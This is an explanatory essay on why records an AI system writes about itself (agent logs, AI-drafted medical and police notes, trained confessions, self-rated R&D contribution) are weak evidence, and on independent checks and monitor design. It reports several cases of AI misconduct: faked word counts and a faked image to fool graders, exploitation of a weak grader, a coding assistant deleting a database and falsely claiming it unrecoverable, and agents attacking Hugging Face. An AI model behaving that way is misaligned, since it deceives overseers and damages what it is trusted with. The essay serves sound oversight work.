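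An analyst who knew about the 80% could correct the count by multiplying it by five. But that percentage can change with every new model, as can the share of violations a monitor catches. To measure it, someone has to compare the log with evidence the agent did not write, and a retailer that has such evidence can count the breaches directly from it.

### Draft medical notes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note that the doctor signs. Other doctors, insurers and auditors rely on the note as the record of the visit, so a mistake in it can affect the patient's care and any later assessment of the scribe.

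*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts.

| Error | Share of drafts | Share with a serious case |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the doctor would have included | 18% | 2.0% |
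| Invented information | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Something from the visit that the draft got wrong or attributed to the wrong person | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Wording or gaps that could lead to unfair treatment | 1.1% | 0.6% |

In 19 drafts (5.3%), the doctors found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly listed a patient as having diabetes. Another left out a scan the doctor had discussed.

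Taylor and colleagues measured errors in drafts, so nobody knows how many of these errors ended up in the signed notes. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes, and doctors had changed nothing in 143 of them (14.9%), though some of those drafts may have been perfect. The doctors also judged the drafts of their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later, so they could not report an omission if they had forgotten the same thing. They were volunteers, and most assessed fewer than the 20 drafts they had been asked to assess.

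For long-term monitoring, the hospital wants to combine doctors' ratings with automatic data on how much they edit the drafts. Editing data are easy to collect but ambiguous. If the share of unedited notes rose from 15% to 30%, the drafts might have improved, or the doctors might have stopped reading them.

Other studies report much lower error rates. *Beyond human ears*, a review, mentions studies with hallucination rates of around 1–3% and explains that some count only factual inaccuracies while others include omissions. A low error rate per item can still leave many notes with errors. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that uses both video and sound. In simulated conversations about patients' medicines, 46 of 2,160 items (2%) were wrong when compared with a human-written reference. In one case, the scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no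 known allergy. If each note had 20 such items and the errors were independent, about a third of notes would contain at least one error.

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch by reading a note. A doctor may notice an invented diagnosis because it looks odd, but nothing in the note shows that a symptom was left out. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and found omissions in all of them.

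Reviewers need the recording to find omissions reliably. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, in which clinicians audited their own notes, describes independent validation as difficult because the vendors' models are proprietary. Outsiders can't inspect those models, but a reviewer can compare a note with a recording without knowing how the software works. Privacy is a more practical obstacle, but a clinic could keep only a small random sample of recordings, with patients' consent, as the retailer can with its conversations.

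### Police reports and the first draft

Draft One, made by the police-equipment company Axon, transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and turns the transcript into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. Prosecutors may use the report to decide on charges, and the officer may rely on it in court months later.

Some mistakes by such tools are easy to spot. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) describes a Heber City police report that said an officer had turned into a frog, because his camera had picked up a Disney film in the background. *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, a Federation of American Scientists memo, points out that a different film could have caused a far more dangerous error.

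The memo also describes a 2025 project at Carnegie Mellon University that tested three kinds of generative AI. According to the information given to the AI in one assault case, nobody had taken the victim to hospital, but the report stated that the victim had refused to go. The researchers then asked experienced officers to correct reports with planted errors. The officers missed many of them, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The results show a weakness but not how large it is, because the memo gives no error rates and the officers had no training in editing AI text.

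The ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, discusses a blind experiment in which 92 senior officers read 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The officers could not tell which reports were AI-assisted, but they rated those reports as less accurate, by the equivalent of a drop from the 50th percentile to the 36th. These ratings are impressions, and measuring the true error rate would require comparing the reports with the footage. In its own blind study, Axon asked reviewers about completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence, but not accuracy.

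Until late 2025, Draft One deleted its first draft once the officer had finished with it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, investigated the product in July 2025 and quoted an Axon manager saying this was deliberate, to spare customers and prosecutors "more disclosure headaches". As a result, nobody could establish whether the officer or the software had written a false sentence in a signed report. Some forces also could not list the reports that officers had drafted with AI. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told the EFF that they could not search for such reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County found more than 3,000 from about four months because it required a disclosure in the text of each one. Without some label of this kind, an auditor cannot identify the AI-drafted reports to take a sample of them.

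California changed the rules with a law known as SB 524, which has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. The text in AGORA's *California SB 524* requires a police agency to do the following:

- identify the AI program in the report and state that someone used AI to write it;
- have the officer sign to confirm that the facts are correct;
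- keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report;
- keep a record, for the same period, of who used the AI and which footage it drew on.

Utah's law, which the EFF compares with California's, requires a disclaimer and the officer's certification. Readers can learn from these that AI was involved, but they need the saved draft to see what the AI contributed.

Axon announced a feature for December 2025 that saves the original draft. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains that the feature is off by default and does not save the officer's later edits. Before the software writes the draft, an officer can also dictate or type extra details for it to include. The system records that the officer added something, but does not store what was added. If an officer types that the suspect reached for his waistband, that claim may appear in the saved draft as though it came from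 the recording.

The footage may also be deleted. SB 524 requires agencies to record which footage the AI used but does not itself require them to keep that footage. Without it, a reviewer can see what the officer changed but not whether the draft or the final version was right. Axon also offers a setting that deletes drafts along with the footage, and advises agencies not to use it if they must keep reports for longer.

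Axon has safeguards meant to make officers read their drafts. One inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. But an officer can remove these sentences and still miss a real error. Another safeguard requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer can meet the requirement without correcting anything. Officers whose drafts are already accurate still have to make unnecessary edits.

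Keeping drafts also matters to defendants. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) considers witness statements in which a language model has invented evidence. It recommends that the prosecution include the faulty draft in its schedule of unused material, the list of items it holds but does not rely on, even if someone corrected the error before the statement was final. It also warns that using a language model to clean up a transcript can introduce new errors, so a transcript is no substitute for the audio.

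### One source counted several times

Intelligence analysts call it circular reporting when information from one source reaches them by several routes and appears to confirm itself. Before the Iraq war, American agencies believed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, largely because of an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, who had made up his account. The US commission that investigated the failure found in 2005 that the Defense Intelligence Agency had distributed almost 100 reports from him. An analyst who counted those reports would have seen abundant evidence, but it all depended on one man.

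Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the refund agent is within its limit or over it. She then receives four favourable reports, each four times as likely if the agent were within the limit than if it were over. If the reports are independent, the odds that the agent is within its limit become 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256 to 1. If all four repeat the agent's log, they count as only one report, and the odds are 4 to 1. If she treated these repeated reports as independent, she would be 99.6% sure that the agent was within its limit when she should be 80% sure.

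At the retailer, this could happen without anyone noticing. The dashboard, the monthly management report and the developer's quarterly review may all use the agent's log. In a hospital, a scribe could wrongly record that a patient has diabetes. The error could then pass into a referral letter and from there into another doctor's notes, so the next doctor would find the diagnosis in three places.

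A human signature doesn't necessarily add a second source of evidence. An officer who reads the system's draft before writing anything down may adopt its version of events, and an employee who has seen the agent's reason for a refund may look only for evidence that supports it. They can provide more independent evidence if they record their own account or decision before seeing the system's.

To avoid counting a source twice, the retailer has to trace each record back to whoever or whatever produced it.

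| Record | Where it comes from | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the refund | The agent | What the agent recorded |
| Dashboard and management report | The agent's log | Nothing beyond the log |
| Original chat messages | The customer | What the customer claimed, which may be false |
| Delivery scan | The courier | Whether a "lost" parcel arrived |
| Payment record | The payment company | How much the retailer paid, when and to whom |

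Provenance labels preserve the source of each entry. The file would contain "parcel damaged: customer's claim, summarised by the agent" instead of just "parcel damaged". The label has to stay attached when the entry moves to a dashboard. Software outside the agent's control should add the label, because otherwise the agent could mislabel its own guesses as courier data.

Keeping the system's drafts makes it possible to separate its mistakes from people's corrections. If staff review some refunds before payment and correct 30 of the agent's 50 mistakes, the final file contains 20 mistakes and the drafts contain all 50. The final file is the right record for measuring the retailer's losses, and the drafts are the right record for judging whether the agent could work without staff.

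Raw logs, such as original messages, audio and payment records, let a reviewer decide a case again from the beginning. They are useful only if the agent cannot alter them and the retailer keeps them until the review is over.

### Putting the source into the question

The retailer's plan names a data source for its question about policy breaches, but a new analyst under time pressure could still answer from the agent's log and believe she had done her job. It is safer to state in the question itself which evidence counts towards the answer.

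| System | Question that leaves the source open | Question that names it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Do more than 1 in 1,000 decisions break policy? | Do more than 1 in 1,000 break policy, judged from payment, order and courier records and customers' own messages? |
| Hospital alert | Do at least 15% of flagged patients deteriorate? | Among flagged patients whose alerts the hospital withheld at random, do at least 15% deteriorate? |
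| AI scribe | Do more than 1% of notes contain a serious error? | Do more than 1% of signed notes contain a serious error when another clinician compares them with the recording? |
| Police reports | Do officers correct the AI's mistakes? | Do more than 1% of signed reports contain a material error when a reviewer compares them with the footage? |

The agent's log can still help staff find breaches. If the agent records that it paid a refund outside the policy, staff should investigate, because a mistaken system is unlikely to record many false breaches by accident. But an entry that marks a refund as compliant should not count as evidence that it was.

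The retailer also needs a rule for cases without admissible evidence. Suppose reviewers sample 3,000 decisions and find 150 in which the customer reported damage by phone and only the agent's summary of the call remains. The analyst should report these separately as undetermined, as with customers who don't let staff read their messages. The retailer could set a limit for these too, such as 1% of decisions, and require the agent to get a photograph before paying for damage whenever the share exceeds it.

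## When the model reports on itself

A retailer that no longer trusts its refund agent's log could ask the agent whether it broke the policy in a particular conversation. The answer would be a self-report, a model's statement about its own conduct, errors or contribution. Self-reports are easy to collect, and a model may supply details that nobody else recorded, such as which rule it applied. But the retailer would again be judging the agent by evidence that the agent produced.

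Developers use models' self-reports to find misconduct, measure how much work the models do and describe incidents. Sometimes they ask another copy of the model, or a closely related one, but its report is less independent than it seems.

### Confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) described a way to train models to admit misconduct. It works as follows:

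1. The model answers a user's request in the ordinary way.
2. A system message, which comes from the operator and not from the user, asks for a confession about that answer.
3. The model lists every instruction and constraint the answer should have met, including implied ones. It assesses whether the answer met each of them, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements.
4. During training, a separate model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score affects only the confession. The reward for the main answer stays the same whatever the model admits.

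The separation matters because the reward for the main answer depends on many things, such as correctness, style and what users like, and a model can sometimes earn it by only appearing to succeed. If admitting this lowered the reward, training would teach the model to hide what it had done. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence to persuade the grader that it had complied, but reported in its confession that it had not.

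OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model in this way and tested it on material unlike its training data. The tests were meant to provoke misconduct, including scheming, exploiting loopholes, breaking instructions and inventing facts. The probability of a false negative averaged 4.4%.

OpenAI describes a false negative as the model not complying and then not confessing. On that definition, the 4.4% false negative rate is a share of all answers, including the good ones, so the share of misconduct that goes unreported is higher. That share would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved in half the cases and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

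Another experiment used a weak grader for both the answer and the confession. The model learned to exploit the grader, so its answers scored higher with that grader while a stronger evaluator found them getting worse. Over the same period its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure to comply. OpenAI attributes this to the truth, with evidence, usually being easier to tell than a consistent made-up story that gets past a judge.

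When the method failed, the instructions were usually ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. This is reassuring about the model's honesty but a serious limitation for the retailer. If the refund agent wrongly accepts that a parcel arrived damaged, it detects no error to report. The breaches missing from its confessions are probably much the same ones that it logs as compliant.

### What the training has shown

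OpenAI calls its work a proof of concept, and the experiments were small. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher whose group has tried similar training, doubts that OpenAI's experiments show improved honesty.

Marks accepts that training for honest self-reports can carry over to unfamiliar situations. In his group's experiments, this training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five new settings, three of which used models that researchers had trained to lie. But he thinks it works only if the training includes situations where the model would otherwise have lied. When another team removed the lies from its training data, nearly all the benefit disappeared.

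This is why Marks has doubts about confessions. OpenAI's tests pushed the model to misbehave but did not clearly give it a reason to lie about the misbehavior afterwards. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without special training, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in its confessions before or after that training. Marks therefore suspects that the training made the confessions more thorough instead of more honest. His group also tried to create a separate channel for honest answers, but it did no better than training the model to be honest in general.

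OpenAI's researchers agreed that they had not chosen the tests to provoke dishonest confessions. They pointed to the weak-grader experiment, in which the model learned to deceive one judge and still confessed to another. But they had not repeated it without confession training, so they could not say how much of the improvement that training caused. Marks expected that confessions might have improved without it.

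*Split Personality Training*, published in February 2026, develops the idea further but does not replicate OpenAI's result. It puts the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model does its main work. Training the adapter therefore cannot change how the model normally behaves, which is a possible side effect of confession training because that method alters the same weights that produce the main answer. A developer would still have to test the adapter on a model with a reason to conceal something.

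Asking a model about its habits works much worse than asking about an answer it has just given. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models abstract descriptions of situations and compared their predictions of their own behaviour with what they did. The correlation for direct self-reports was 0.04, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. It rose to 0.22 when the models only had to choose which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour. Questions about AI assistants in general reached 0.16, which suggests that much of that signal was not about the particular model.

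The models also understated their harmful behaviour, by 0.19 on average and by 0.42 on one benchmark. An error of 0.19 would turn a true rate of 50% into a reported 31%. A retailer should therefore not ask its agent, "How often do you break the refund policy?" It could instead ask the agent about individual refunds and check a sample of the answers.

### A model that rates its own contribution

Anthropic has used Claude to measure how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, one of several measures meant to let the public follow AI development. The index uses the AL0 to AL5 scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The definitions and August results below come from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

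| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | AI works fully autonomously | None |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | People do more of the work, and at AL0 all of it | Less than 10% |

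In February, the share at AL4 had been below 1%. Anthropic classified the work using Slack messages and other internal documents. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, researchers sampled 20% of activities each week in July, and a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks.

Anthropic also compared the tasks with a set from January and found no increase in entirely new kinds of work done by people. If the list omitted such work, Claude's share could look too high. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 listed tasks, but staff have taken on 30 new tasks that the list omits. Claude's true share would be 26 of 130, or 20%.

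The comparison does not test whether Claude labelled each task correctly, and the line between AL3 and AL4 is a matter of judgement. A person who gives an agent one long prompt and then corrects it six times could be supervising or directing closely. If Claude wrongly labelled one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, a reported share of 26% would mean a true share of about 19%. With 15,000 tasks, random sampling error would be less than one percentage point, so a larger sample would help little.

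A constant error of this kind could not explain the whole increase since February. If half the work had been at AL3 then, the same rater would have put at least 5% at AL4, but Anthropic reported less than 1%. An error that grew over time could explain more of the increase. For example, agents might have started writing more of the messages and documents, and describing their own part in more detail than people had.

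Anthropic could test the labels by having staff classify 1,000 random tasks without seeing Claude's answers. That would estimate the AL4 share to within about 2.7 percentage points, enough to distinguish 26% from 19%. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures such as this one.

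Staff can't reliably estimate the effect from memory, because people's self-reports have similar weaknesses. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Benchmark scores for the company's models were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, but that figure reflects the speed of the whole company rather than of individual employees. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into their answers.

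### Whether models favour their own work

Self-preference is a model's tendency to score its own output above other output that people consider equally good. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) studied it with news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. The models they tested could often recognise their own summaries. When further training made a model better at recognising its own text, it also favoured that text more strongly.

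A different model can still be a biased judge. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Replacing one Claude model with another as the judge may therefore leave much of the bias in place.

More recent evidence shows that AI judges can overrate new models, whoever made them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that opened finished work in ordinary software and decided whether a client would accept it. The center adjusted the judge on four earlier systems until its overall acceptance rate matched the human rate of 3.3%. When the judge assessed two newer models, it accepted far too much of their work, and the center kept its human judges. The work can also mislead a judge. For example, GPT-5.5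 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a 3D model it was supposed to build.

The center's experience shows that a model's agreement with people in February would not guarantee agreement in August, when both the work and the rater may have changed. This doesn't prove that Claude's figure of 26% is too high. Claude was classifying who did the work, not rating its quality, and a model might understate its own part.

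### Incident reports drafted by AI

Companies also use language models to write up what went wrong. *Accelerating incident response using generative AI* (2024) describes how Google's security staff used one to draft incident summaries. They produced summaries 51% faster, and reviewers rated these 10% higher than summaries written by people. An employee could accept, edit or discard each draft. Anthropic's Clio similarly relies on Claude's summaries of conversations.

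A high quality rating means that a summary is clear and covers the material its author had, but that material may have been incomplete. The problem is worse if the system that caused the incident also supplied the material. The coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025 also falsely reported to its operators that they could not restore it. Anyone who copied that claim into the incident report would have given up on data that the company could still recover.

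Suppose the refund agent pays the same claim forty times and then drafts the report. A reviewer can split the draft into separate statements and look for other evidence on each one.

| Statement in the agent's draft | Evidence that could confirm it |
|---|---|
| One customer received forty payments | The payment company's records |
| The customer had reported a damaged parcel | The customer's original messages |
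| The agent stopped as soon as the error appeared | The times of the payments and of the first alert |
| A delayed confirmation from the bank caused the repeats | An engineer's attempt to reproduce the fault |

The last statement is the hardest to check and matters most, because the retailer will choose its repair based on it. If the bank was not the cause, the agent may do the same thing again after the repair. Reporting deadlines make it more tempting to accept a plausible cause, since a developer with two or fifteen days to report a serious incident may not finish the engineer's tests in time. The developer can still send the report and mark the cause as unconfirmed.

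Automated systems may also decide which incidents people hear about. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that a monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so the monitor blocked over 21,000 actions.

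A second system examined the records afterwards. Each week it sent about 100,000 transcripts to further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases went to people. The system flagged one or two transcripts per 1,000, so it probably examined 50 to 100 million a week, and people saw perhaps one in every one to two million. Those 50 cases may well have been the right ones, but only a random sample of the others could confirm that. Tests have shown that models can sometimes evade monitors, so a lack of alerts is by itself weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

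Summaries written by people can also contain mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. Someone who read only the summary could not have noticed the error. The retailer can make the same mistake if it treats a blank confession as a statement that the agent followed the policy.

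### The arithmetic of dependence

A retailer might add a second automated check to make up for weak self-reports. That check helps less if it misses the same violations the self-reports miss.

Suppose each check misses a share p of violations. If their errors are independent, both miss a given violation with probability p × p. The correlation ρ between two yes-or-no errors of equal frequency is the excess over that figure, divided by p(1 − p). Rearranging the definition gives:

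share both miss = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

With p = 10%, this is 1% + ρ × 9%. The last column applies the result to a month in which the refund agent commits 400 breaches.

| Correlation between the errors | Share both checks miss | Breaches both miss, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 22 |
| 1 (always fail together) | 10% | 40 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second check misses 55% of the breaches that got past the first, even though it misses only 10% of breaches overall. Together the two checks miss 5.5% of breaches. Replacing the second with an independent check that misses half of all breaches would lower that to 5%. A simple comparison of refunds with courier records may therefore be more useful than a second model that reads the agent's explanations, even if the model is much more accurate.

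Adding more checks of the same kind soon stops helping. Suppose several checks share a blind spot that covers 5.3% of breaches, and each independently misses 5% of the rest. Each check then misses about 10% of all breaches, and the correlation between any two is about 0.5. Ten of them together would still miss the 5.3% in the blind spot. Three independent checks that each missed 10% would together miss 0.1%.

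There is good reason to expect such correlations between AI models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so random mistakes would have matched only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, and the more accurate models did so even when different companies had built them.

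The retailer can measure the dependence between its checks by running known breaches through both. Suppose it uses 200 breaches and each check misses 20. If their errors were independent, about two breaches would get past both checks. If 11 do, the correlation between the errors is about 0.5. The known breaches have to resemble real ones, including cases in which the agent sincerely accepted a false story. If staff invent only obvious breaches, both checks will catch nearly all of them, and the test won't reveal the kinds of breach that both miss.

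### What an outside check needs

An outside organisation can also depend on the system or the company it examines if it sees only what the company selects. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much access it can take to answer a difficult question, in this case how far AI had accelerated Anthropic's progress. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for this acceleration.

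From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers examined information on training and computing power, saw results for unreleased models and interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain too.

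The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. With its extra access, METR reached a higher estimate because it included newer models that the company had not released. In September, Anthropic had still reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

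Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what drives the acceleration would help others go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but it means the public has to trust METR's judgement. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material.

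METR also relied partly on the company's data. The benchmark index was Anthropic's own version of one from Epoch AI, so an error in the index could have affected METR's estimate.

Investigating an incident requires access to different material. METR had also investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and published its findings in August. To reconstruct an attack by many agents, an outsider needs their timestamped messages, commands and reasoning. A summary by the developer, or by one of its models, could leave out the exchange that explains why the attack began.

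At the retailer, an outside reviewer would need to choose the sample of refunds, get the payment and courier records directly from the companies that keep them, and know which model version made each decision. The reviewer should also be free to publish a list of whatever the retailer withheld.

### When a self-report is enough

An agent's report of its own breach should be enough to open an inquiry, because an unnecessary inquiry takes little time. Suppose the agent reports 36 of its 40 breaches in a month, and wrongly reports a breach in 1% of its other decisions, or about 400. Staff would need about 36 hours to check all 436 reports at five minutes each. If that is too much, they can check a random selection. A report of no breach should never prevent an inquiry that other evidence would justify.

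A self-report counts as evidence about how often the agent breaks policy only if someone has measured the error rate of the current model version's self-reports on cases with known answers. Those cases should include situations where the model could gain from a false answer, since Marks objects that tests without them reveal little about honesty. Even then, the agent's confession, log and summary of the same conversation count as one source, as in circular reporting.

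To close a question, the retailer needs evidence that does not depend on the agent. Suppose the agent reports 36 of its own breaches, and staff confirm them from payment and courier records. If the agent reports 90% of its breaches, the true total is 40, just within its limit. If it reports only 60%, the total is 60, which is over the limit. The retailer can't tell from the reports alone which total is right, so it can't use them to conclude that the agent has stayed within the limit.

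It can reach the opposite conclusion more easily. Once staff have confirmed 41 breaches, the agent is over its limit, however many others it failed to report. Similarly, one confirmed confession is enough to show that the agent has sent a customer's address to another person, which even 40,000 denials could not rule out.

Independent evidence can take more time or money to gather than the answer is worth, and sometimes it does not exist, so the retailer can accept the agent's own account for small matters, such as which of two confusing rules to rewrite first. For a decision about the refund permission, it should treat cases supported only by the agent's account as undetermined.
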